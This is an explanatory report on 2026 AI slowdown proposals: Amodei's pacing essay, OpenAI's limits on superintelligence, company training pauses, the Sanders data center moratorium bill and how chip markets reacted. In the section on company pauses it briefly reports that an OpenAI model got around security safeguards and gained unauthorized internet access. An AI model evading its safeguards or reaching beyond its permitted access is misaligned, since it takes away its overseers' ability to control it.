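Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A compute cap would stop a very large training run even if the resulting model were harmless, while a capability threshold could stop a small run that produced a dangerous model, but only if someone had a reliable test for the danger.

A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, offers one argument for measuring capability. In a comment in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he says that a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it. If so, a developer under a fixed compute cap could keep making its models more capable.

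Other proposals would limit compute according to how it is used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move compute away from research meant to make models more capable. In the paper's worked example, an AI company cuts the share of its compute that goes to this research from 64 to 19 percent. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for research that does not increase capabilities, including safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

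The company sharply slows its capabilities research but uses its data centers as fully as before, with the share of idle chips still at 7 percent. It could have good commercial reasons to build more data centers. The example distinguishes slowing AI research from slowing infrastructure more clearly than most of the letters and essays do.

### Where chips and data centers come in

The hardware restrictions in Amodei's November essay are aimed at China. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from China to data centers, according to InfoCom's Greek-language article *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that these controls would help preserve the American lead and so give American companies room to develop their models more slowly and carefully. A reader who sees only that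 he wants to "slow AI" and "restrict chips" could easily conclude that he wants fewer data centers in the United States.

Concern about China is also one of Amodei's three reasons for opposing a full pause. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

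Mowshowitz replies in thezvi that the China argument seems to be about a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and would not rule out one that included China. He therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build the technology safely, or of how it would find out if it could not.

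Leicht objects to a pause for a different reason. He thinks developers who halted and later resumed could be in a worse position than when they stopped. He prefers pacing because a government could let development go faster or slower depending on how well society was coping.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared industry standards.

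The first principle is a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Under the second principle, which resembles Amodei's thresholds, a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards before it goes beyond a set level of capability. The safeguards for the first threshold should ensure that people can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

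In one respect, the first principle goes further than Amodei's thresholds, under which a company could continue once its safety measures matched its model's capabilities. OpenAI's limit could hold back even a perfectly aligned model.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each token, a word or piece of a word, that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

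perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for shared measures of progress in an essay on November 22, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

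Perplexity would make a poor threshold on its own because it measures what a model learned in pretraining and misses improvements from later training. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A threshold based only on perplexity could therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. According to InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

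The statement leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It does not mention chips or data centers, and it describes continued work on smarter AI as imperative.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. On August 18, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Brockman later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" so that engineers could work on protecting its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

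The September pause was broader. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The company said at the time that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition. In its November statement, OpenAI said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but it did not say how long the pause had lasted.

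Anthropic postponed a training run that had not yet begun, moving the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay would be longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident or specific concern had caused the delay. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about it in a filing on October 26, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post.

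Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports. The length of the delay is also a poor measure of how much research stopped. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research inside Anthropic had continued and would make up for some, but not all, of the lost time.

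Anthropic also introduced a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, for which he proposes a minimum of 60 days. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic's researchers will not use it to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Safety work can be hard to separate from work on capabilities, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful.

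Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter article, that dozens of technical staff had also moved from training and running models to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were about to follow. He adds that Amodei described all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### What kept running

Both companies kept releasing and selling models while they called for a slower pace. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies still releasing advanced models.

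Neither Amodei nor Altman had promised to stop releasing models, so such releases do not show that the companies broke their promises, though a customer would have noticed little change.

By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. This pause is more visible to customers than the pretraining delay, but development inside the company can continue. Anthropic had similarly held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

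The table groups the main proposals and pauses into four kinds. None of them would stop data center construction in the United States.

| Kind of slowdown | Examples | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Work on existing models | At least six months pass |
| Halt | OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
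| Delay | Anthropic's postponed pretraining | The start of one large training run | Smaller-scale research, safety work and sales of existing models | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety, in January at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of a new model to make later models more capable | Safety work with the new model, and other research | 14 days pass |
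| Waiting period | Amodei's proposed law | Use of a much more capable model to improve the next frontier models | Safety work with the new model, and other research | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency extends the wait |
| Conditional ban | The 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | All other AI development | Broad scientific agreement on safety, and strong public support |
| Conditional ban | Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or deployment of a model that passes a threshold without matching safety measures | Development below the threshold | Safety and security improve to match |
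| Conditional ban | OpenAI's capability thresholds | Progress beyond a threshold | Development below the threshold | The developer shows that it has sufficient safeguards |

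## Is the federal AI Data Center Moratorium bill a safety pause?

The AI Data Center Moratorium bill would halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in the Senate as S. 4214 on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. The bill would not require any company to stop training, using or releasing a model, although Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez present it as a pause in AI development. It is therefore a construction moratorium, though its motive and the condition for ending it are partly about safety.

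### What would stop

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center by its use or its equipment. A site counts if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or the capacity to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Connected sites under the same control count as one, so a developer could not avoid the limit by splitting a campus into small buildings.

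The bill does not define "at scale", and the test based on use has no minimum size. A 5-megawatt site that only answers chatbot queries might therefore be covered, although it would be far too small to fall under New York's order.

Under the bill, companies could not start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of these data centers. Half-finished projects would have to stop, whereas local moratoria usually allow already approved projects to continue. New York has exemptions for research and medical care, but the federal bill does not.

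The word "upgrading" could matter most to frontier developers. The bill counts equipment and server racks as part of a data center, so regulators might treat replacing old chips with new ones as an upgrade. Existing data centers would then be limited to roughly the compute they have. If regulators read the word more narrowly, companies could keep installing better chips in existing buildings.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says this would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. But the required laws cover labor and the environment as well as safety, so a country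 with strict rules for AI models could still be denied exports, and most American allies probably would be. The export ban would also outlast the moratorium, because it ends for each country only when that country has passed such laws.

### What would have to happen before construction resumed

The moratorium would end only after Congress had enacted laws that meet all of the conditions below, one of which expressly lifts the ban.

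| Subject | What the laws must ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' health and well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
| Labor | Policies prevent job losses caused by AI; the public shares in the wealth of AI companies; new data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards |
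| Energy | New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills |
| Environment | New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local consent | Affected communities can approve or reject each data center |
| Public money | New data centers receive no government subsidies |

The conditions on data centers also apply to upgrades of existing data centers. Only the safety condition concerns the models. If Congress passed a strict AI safety law and nothing else, the moratorium would continue.

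The safety condition requires approval only before an AI product's release, which could be too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack. The bill also does not specify who would review products, which tests reviewers would use or how safe a product must be.

Some of the conditions would be impossible to meet literally. For example, no law can guarantee that AI displaces no workers. In practice, Congress would judge whether its own laws were good enough, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The moratorium would therefore end with a vote in Congress, whereas a typical safety pause ends with a finding about the safety of AI models.

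Meanwhile, the Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center. The bill lists eleven subjects for these reports, including water, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and financing, but not the number of AI chips at the site or the models that companies train there. A regulator could therefore read every report without learning whether a dangerous training run was under way.

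### How the bill uses the warnings about AI

Sanders opened the bill with ten warnings about AI, most of them from company heads. Six are about AI or robots replacing workers. In another, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says there is a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. Only the last is about a data center's use of resources, specifically the electricity that Meta's site in Louisiana will consume.

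A second list cites calls to regulate or slow AI from Elon Musk, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, along with the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported. These people were talking about AI development. Hassabis and Amodei also said they would support a slowdown only if others joined in, and a halt to American construction would not meet that condition.

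The 2023 letter called on governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories refused to pause. That moratorium would have covered the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but Sanders's office quoted those words to support a moratorium on data centers. Both proposals are called moratoriums and have partly the same motive, so a reader could easily make the same mistake.

### Which reason comes first

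Commentators disagree about whether Sanders is mainly worried about AI safety, partly because they are reading different statements, and he has repeatedly changed the order in which he gives his reasons for the moratorium.

| Occasion | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|
| Video, December 16, 2025 | The power of billionaires; jobs; children's isolation |
| Statement on Denver's moratorium, February 23, 2026 | Environment and electricity costs; jobs; loss of control over AI |
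| Senate speech, February 25 | The power of billionaires; jobs; human relationships and children; loss of control over AI; environment |
| Announcement of the bill, March 25 | AI safety; workers; electricity costs, communities and the environment |
| The bill's exit conditions | AI safety; workers; the effects of data centers |

Common Dreams and Tom's Hardware both described the December video, but neither mentioned a warning that humans could lose control of AI. Less than two weeks later, Sanders told CNN that some experts believe AI could soon surpass human intelligence (The Washington Times, 2025). He raised loss of control in both of his February statements.

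In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the consumer group Public Knowledge, writes that Sanders puts the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and AI safety last. She infers that the real motive is opposition to local construction. The order she describes matches his statement on Denver, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, and she discusses Denver in the same passage. But the March announcement starts with safety.

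Reporters who covered the March announcement also emphasized different reasons for the bill. The Associated Press report *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) began with protection for workers, consumers and the environment. VTDigger (2026) began with Sanders calling AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race". Someone who read only one of these reports could easily misjudge the bill's purpose.

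Ocasio-Cortez's emphasis is different again. Her announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), summarizes the bill in the same order as in March but replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), still contains the original phrase.

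The order of Sanders's reasons is weak evidence of what he cares about most, because a statement about Denver's moratorium would naturally begin with Denver's concerns. Purser herself thinks his worry about AI is sincere.

### The case for a lever that Congress can reach

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) reports that Sanders described the bill as a way to slow AI by targeting data centers. In his February speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he argued that Congress was far behind in understanding AI and needed time to make it safe, protect workers and limit the environmental damage.

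Congress has good reasons to start by halting data center construction. An official can see whether a company is building a large data center, but needs a reliable test to know whether a new model has a dangerous capability. Congress could stop construction before anyone had agreed on such a test. Many voters would also welcome a halt. An ABC News poll found that 66 percent of Americans oppose building more data centers in the country, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

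A moratorium could also change who benefits from delay. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls it the only leverage people have to force democratic control of AI. A company can now keep building data centers while Congress fails to agree on AI rules. Under the moratorium, it would need Congress to act before it could build again, so it might drop its opposition to safety rules.

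But this leverage exists only once the moratorium is law. A Congress willing to stop the whole industry from building data centers might also be willing to pass safety rules directly. Supporters could answer that legislators find it easier to agree on a halt than on the details of AI regulation. Even so, companies would push for the weakest law that ended the halt, and those with the most existing compute could wait longest.

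### Purser's objections

Purser calls the moratorium a "double-bank shot", after a pool shot that bounces off two cushions. Congress would regulate buildings to limit compute, and limit compute to slow AI capabilities. She thinks the plan would fail to achieve even its own goal, partly because construction would move abroad.

She also argues that the bill defines AI data centers too broadly. AI accounted for only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and ordinary business and cloud computing sites can also have 20 megawatts of capacity and dense racks. She leaves the liquid-cooling test out of her summary, so the bill's definition is broader than the one she criticizes.

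A narrower definition that exempted general-purpose cloud sites would let AI developers keep expanding, because they can rent compute from cloud companies. Regulating buildings to stop the growth of AI compute is therefore hard to do without affecting other uses. But the bill also covers sites that only run existing models, which most safety pauses would not restrict.

Purser also objects that the bill combines too many aims. She calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and thinks tying them together makes each one less likely to become law. Sanders sees them as parts of one problem, since he objects to a few billionaires making decisions that will reshape the economy, democracy and humanity's future. A reader commenting on her article defends the combination as a way to build a coalition. Combining the aims may help the bill win support, but it makes the moratorium harder to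 end, because a legislator who wanted only AI safety rules would also have to settle disputes over union labor and subsidies.

The export provision has the same problem. Purser supports strong controls on chip exports and thinks American influence over the chip supply could help countries coordinate on AI safety, but she objects to using that influence to promote American labor and environmental priorities.

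Her most serious objection is that the sponsors have no plan for the time they would gain. She would rather Congress protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund an AI safety institute with the power to require evaluations of frontier models. Congress could do all of this without stopping construction.

This criticism is only partly fair, because the bill does require a system of federal approval. But it creates no agency to design that system and provides no money for safety research. Developers could release new models without federal approval throughout the moratorium, since the review would begin only under the laws that end it.

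### A disagreement on the left

Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* attacks the moratorium from the left. It calls the bill "a terrible idea" that would probably increase the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. It argues that the real task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops, rather than take the tempting shortcut of local opposition and red tape.

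The worry about wealth is plausible, because a national halt would protect existing owners from new competitors, as local moratoria do. But a ban on upgrades would hurt those owners too.

Supporters of the moratorium also want democratic control of AI. They think companies will not accept it unless Congress first takes away something the companies need. The bill's exit conditions include several forms of democratic control, such as federal approval of AI products and a local veto over data centers. However, the local veto covers only building and upgrading data centers. A town could reject a new data center because of its noise, but would have no say over the models a company trained in an existing one nearby.

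### Sanders's other bill is a safety pause

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill aimed directly at AI development, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

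*Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentary hostile to both bills, reports that the pause would cover every AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems until the agency was fully staffed and had issued its rules.

The five questions from earlier show how differently the two bills work.

| Question | Data center moratorium bill | Superintelligence bill |
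|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Construction and upgrading of AI data centers, and many exports of AI hardware | Advanced AI development, temporarily; superintelligence, permanently |
| Why? | AI safety, jobs, electricity costs and the environment | Humans could lose control of AI |
| Who decides? | Congress | Congress orders the pause, and a new agency writes the safety rules |
| How long, or what ends it? | Until Congress meets all the conditions and expressly lifts the ban | Until the agency is running and has rules in place; the ban on superintelligence has no end |
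| What may continue? | Training, use and release of models with existing compute | Data center construction and less advanced AI development |

The moratorium bill is not a safety pause, because it would not stop any work on models or their release. It resembles the earlier example of a county that stops building permits because its legislators fear superhuman AI. The bill's condition for ending the moratorium is more ambitious than the county's, since it requires rules for AI products. Over several years, a shortage of new compute might still slow frontier AI development.

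### The bill after the November elections

Neither version has become law. S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists no later action and no cosponsors. Heffernan reports that the House version had 20 cosponsors by early November, all Democrats.

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and two days later Sanders called for a national moratorium "now". On November 17, several current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely decides which bills reach the House floor. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy costs, the grid and pollution.

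Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted her party to begin with a pause in advanced AI development, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. Her proposals would not stop data center construction, though UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* reported them alongside Sanders's demand.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, has also called for a moratorium. He urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). His earlier bill would make data centers supply their own power so that they do not raise other customers' electricity bills. Supporting a moratorium does not commit him to Sanders's conditions on AI safety or wealth sharing.

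The elections improved the bill's prospects, but it still isn't likely to pass. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, would probably veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats' first bills since the elections have been narrower. At least a dozen members of Congress have proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on public land, which would not restrict private sites or AI models.

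## Why did investors read a call for safer AI as a call for fewer chips?

Chip shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, although the essay did not ask anyone to buy fewer chips or build fewer data centers. Investors were mostly forecasting that developers would need less new compute if they improved their models more slowly, and that the companies supplying it would earn less. Interest rates and oil prices also weighed on shares that day. Chip shares soon recovered, then fell much further in November, when investors feared limits on construction itself.

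### From Saturday's essay to Monday's sale

The essay appeared on a Saturday, so commentators could interpret it before any stock exchange opened. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* explained the worry that AI companies that slowed their development might also spend less on computing, which would hurt chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Micron. It also reported a warning by the technology investor Jason Calacanis that AI stocks could fall more than 10 percent on Monday. Most analysts who spoke to Bloomberg expected only a short dip, because demand for chips and power still exceeded supply, according to Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama's *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (2026).

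Asian exchanges opened first. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 percent shortly after trading began, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026), which cites Reuters. That low is the most quoted figure of the day. The Tribune's *Global AI stocks slide as tech leaders call for a slower development* (2026) put SoftBank's fall at just over 11 percent. SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, lost more than 5 percent.

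The Tribune also reported that Nasdaq 100 futures were down 1.3 percent. These contracts let investors bet on an index of large, mainly technology companies before the New York exchanges open. By 6:47 a.m. New York time the loss was 1.56 percent, according to Nishant and Lakshmi's Reuters report, *AI safety warnings spark tech stock slide* (2026). The index itself closed only 0.82 percent lower, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), so the early figures overstated the day's loss.

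Chipmakers did much worse than the rest. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, was down almost 6 percent in the morning, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Nvidia closed down 3.4 percent, and Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials each lost between 7 and 10 percent.

Other technology companies gained. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, three of the largest buyers of AI chips, rose 1.4 to almost 2 percent that morning. The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose, and three cybersecurity companies gained 12 to 14 percent.

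These differences are better evidence of what investors were thinking than the fall in any index. Software shares had dropped earlier in the year because investors feared that new AI models would take over the companies' business. If those shares rose on the news, some investors had evidently understood that Amodei wanted models to improve more slowly, since a worry about building permits would have given them little reason to buy shares in a software company like Adobe.

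### Why slower models could mean fewer chips

The asset manager Invesco explained the reasoning most clearly. It attributes the growth in demand for compute to better models and wider adoption. Models have improved largely because developers used more compute, both to train them and to let finished models work through a problem in many steps. Adoption adds to demand because running models for each new user takes compute. A deliberate slowdown at the frontier would weaken the demand that comes from better models but not the demand that comes from wider adoption.

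Invesco also explains why a few statements by company heads could move prices so much. Investors know a fair amount about the supply of compute, such as how many data centers companies are building and how many chips they can get. They know far less about demand, including how much AI developers spend on compute and how much an average user consumes, so they pay close attention to what the biggest buyers say about their plans.

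Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the large cloud companies would keep building to meet demand if AI kept improving quickly. If progress slowed, they could stop adding capacity and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could then keep growing while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. This would be good for Alphabet and Microsoft and bad for Nvidia, which matches how their shares moved that morning.

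An investor could sell without thinking this outcome was likely. Suppose a chipmaker would lose 30 percent of its value if its customers permanently cut their purchases. If investors raise their estimate of that risk by 10 percentage points, the shares should fall by 3 percent, even though most investors still expect the purchases to continue. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS took roughly this view. He did not expect a massive slowdown but called the debate a significant new risk, because the industry could meet investors' expectations only if the buildout went very well.

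*MÄRKTE USA/Schwächer*, a German market report, quotes a more drastic view from Kathleen Brooks of the broker XTB, who thought the appeals could signal the end of rapid growth in AI infrastructure. Deutsche Bank also asked whether they were the first sign that the investment cycle was weakening. Both were forecasting what companies would do next, not claiming that Amodei had asked for fewer data centers.

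### Why other analysts expected chip sales to continue

KC Rajkumar, an analyst at Lynx Equities Strategies, said investors had misread the essay and that it never calls for a slower hardware buildout. He had also checked with suppliers and found no slowdown in GPU deliveries and no canceled memory orders, according to *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*. He is right about the text, but his supply check is weaker evidence because it came within three days of the essay, and few customers could have changed their orders by then.

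The shortage of chips is a stronger reason to expect sales to continue. When buyers want more chips than factories can make, a drop in demand first shortens the queue, and sales fall only if the drop is larger than the shortage. Liu (2026) reported in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip industry sources expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. These sources have an interest in predicting growth, but they also see the orders that customers place.

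AI adoption could keep growing even if the best models stopped improving. Invesco expects developers to keep using distillation, which trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a more capable one. As prices fall, more people and businesses would use AI, and total demand for compute could still rise.

Safety work needs compute too. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets told Bloomberg that a push for safeguards would bring more investment in cybersecurity and tools for monitoring AI. But safety work alone is unlikely to replace the demand lost from capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example, most of the compute freed from that research goes to serving customers, and far less goes to safety and similar research. Chip sales would therefore depend mainly on whether customers kept wanting more AI.

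Billy Leung of Global X Management argued that slower progress would give companies more time to earn money from what they have already built, and he thought the appeals did not change how much they would spend on chips, power and infrastructure. Luria started from the same idea but reached the opposite conclusion for chipmakers, since a company earning money from its existing data centers may see no need for new ones. Which of them is right depends on whether those data centers are full. If they are, cloud companies need more chips to serve more customers, and Leung is probably right.

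Many investors also doubted that any slowdown would happen. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a halt to training and said that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and he added that Chinese developers were not slowing either. Invesco thought any pause might last only a few weeks.

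### Interest rates, oil and a postponed listing

The essay's effect on the market on Monday, September 14 is hard to separate from the effects of other financial news. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5 percent that day for the first time since 2023, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Traders saw a 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its rate that Wednesday. Oil came close to $110 a barrel because of conflict in the Middle East, and figures from the week before had shown inflation rising.

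Rajkumar thought rising long-term interest rates and geopolitical tension were the real cause of the fall in chip shares. Higher rates hurt fast-growing companies most because investors value them for profits that are years away. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent, but only $56 at 6 percent.

Interest rates probably explain only part of the fall in chip shares, since they do not explain why cybersecurity shares jumped by 12 percent or more on the same day. The timing is also an indication, though only a rough one, that the essay mattered. On Sunday, with stock exchanges closed, contracts tied to SK Hynix were already trading about 2.5 percent lower on Hyperliquid, an online platform that never closes. SK Hynix's shares lost roughly twice as much the next day. However, few people trade such contracts, and there was other news that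 weekend.

SoftBank's stock had a separate reason to fall. Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that he moved the expected listing to 2027. SoftBank would therefore have to wait longer to sell its OpenAI stake on a stock exchange, regardless of demand for chips. This makes its 13.2 percent fall a poor measure of how investors understood pacing.

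Profit-taking may have added to the losses in Asia. The Tribune notes that the chip-heavy stock indexes of South Korea and Taiwan had gained about 60 percent since the start of the year, so many shareholders had large gains to protect.

### How chip shares and orders recovered

Chip shares began to recover on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, as expected. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that Intel reached its highest price in more than two months on Thursday. The ten-year rate was still 4.986 percent, barely below Monday's peak, although traders now expected fewer rate increases over the following year. According to Mint, the selling eased as analysts maintained that the reasons for investing in AI infrastructure had not changed.

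By September 29, Nvidia was trading at about $230, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?*. It had been at about $218 before the essay, a figure calculated from mid-September prices and percentage changes. AMD had gained more than 20 percent since September 15. Nvidia's board had also authorized another $150 billion in share buybacks, which suggests that the directors did not expect sales to collapse.

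Share prices reflect what investors expect, so orders and contracts are better evidence of what companies are doing. In mid-September, Invesco found no sign that Anthropic had changed its investment plans, which included nearly $520 billion in infrastructure commitments. Such commitments run for years, so a developer that postpones one training run may still have to pay for the compute.

AMD's results support the same conclusion. Moadel (2026) reports in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* that AMD's revenue from July to September was 44.7 percent higher than a year earlier and that its data center revenue nearly doubled. Most of those sales came before the essay or from orders placed before it. A remark by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, is more useful because she made it in November: "We do have more demand than we have supply."

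Several chip companies also invested in Anthropic after Amodei called for pacing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026), Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC were among the companies that together bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale when Anthropic listed its shares in November. They may have wanted to strengthen ties with a large customer, and money from a chip supplier can help a developer pay for chips. But they evidently did not expect Anthropic to stop buying chips soon.

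All of this favors the analysts who expected chip sales to continue. But the companies had barely begun pacing, so it does not prove that pacing has no effect on demand. A slowdown that lasted for years and included every large developer would be a much harder test of the analysts' view.

### When investors feared a halt to construction

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, chip shares had their worst day since 2020. This time investors feared an infrastructure slowdown. Mint's *US stock market crash* explains that Democrats had won Congress and the governorships of Ohio, Georgia and Texas, where companies plan large data center investments. Melissa Brown of the investment technology company SimCorp said some of the newly elected officials wanted to slow the buildout but seemed unlikely to stop it, according to Financial Express' *Chip stocks get hammered*.

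UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 percent of the US data center capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). SemiAnalysis expected moratoria to delay only roughly 6 percent of 2027 capacity, but its count of likely delays left out the Texas halt. Investors were reacting to laws that legislators and governors might pass, much as they had reacted in September to a slowdown that developers might carry out.

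The table compares the two days. Where no closing figure is given, the entry states the time.

| | September 14 | November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear about AI | Developers would improve their models more slowly | Officials would block data centers |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | Down almost 6 percent in the morning | Down 12 percent |
| Nvidia | Down 3.4 percent | Down 9 percent |
| AMD | Down 5.2 percent at midday | Down 17 percent |
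| Alphabet | Up almost 2 percent in the morning | Down 2 percent during the day |
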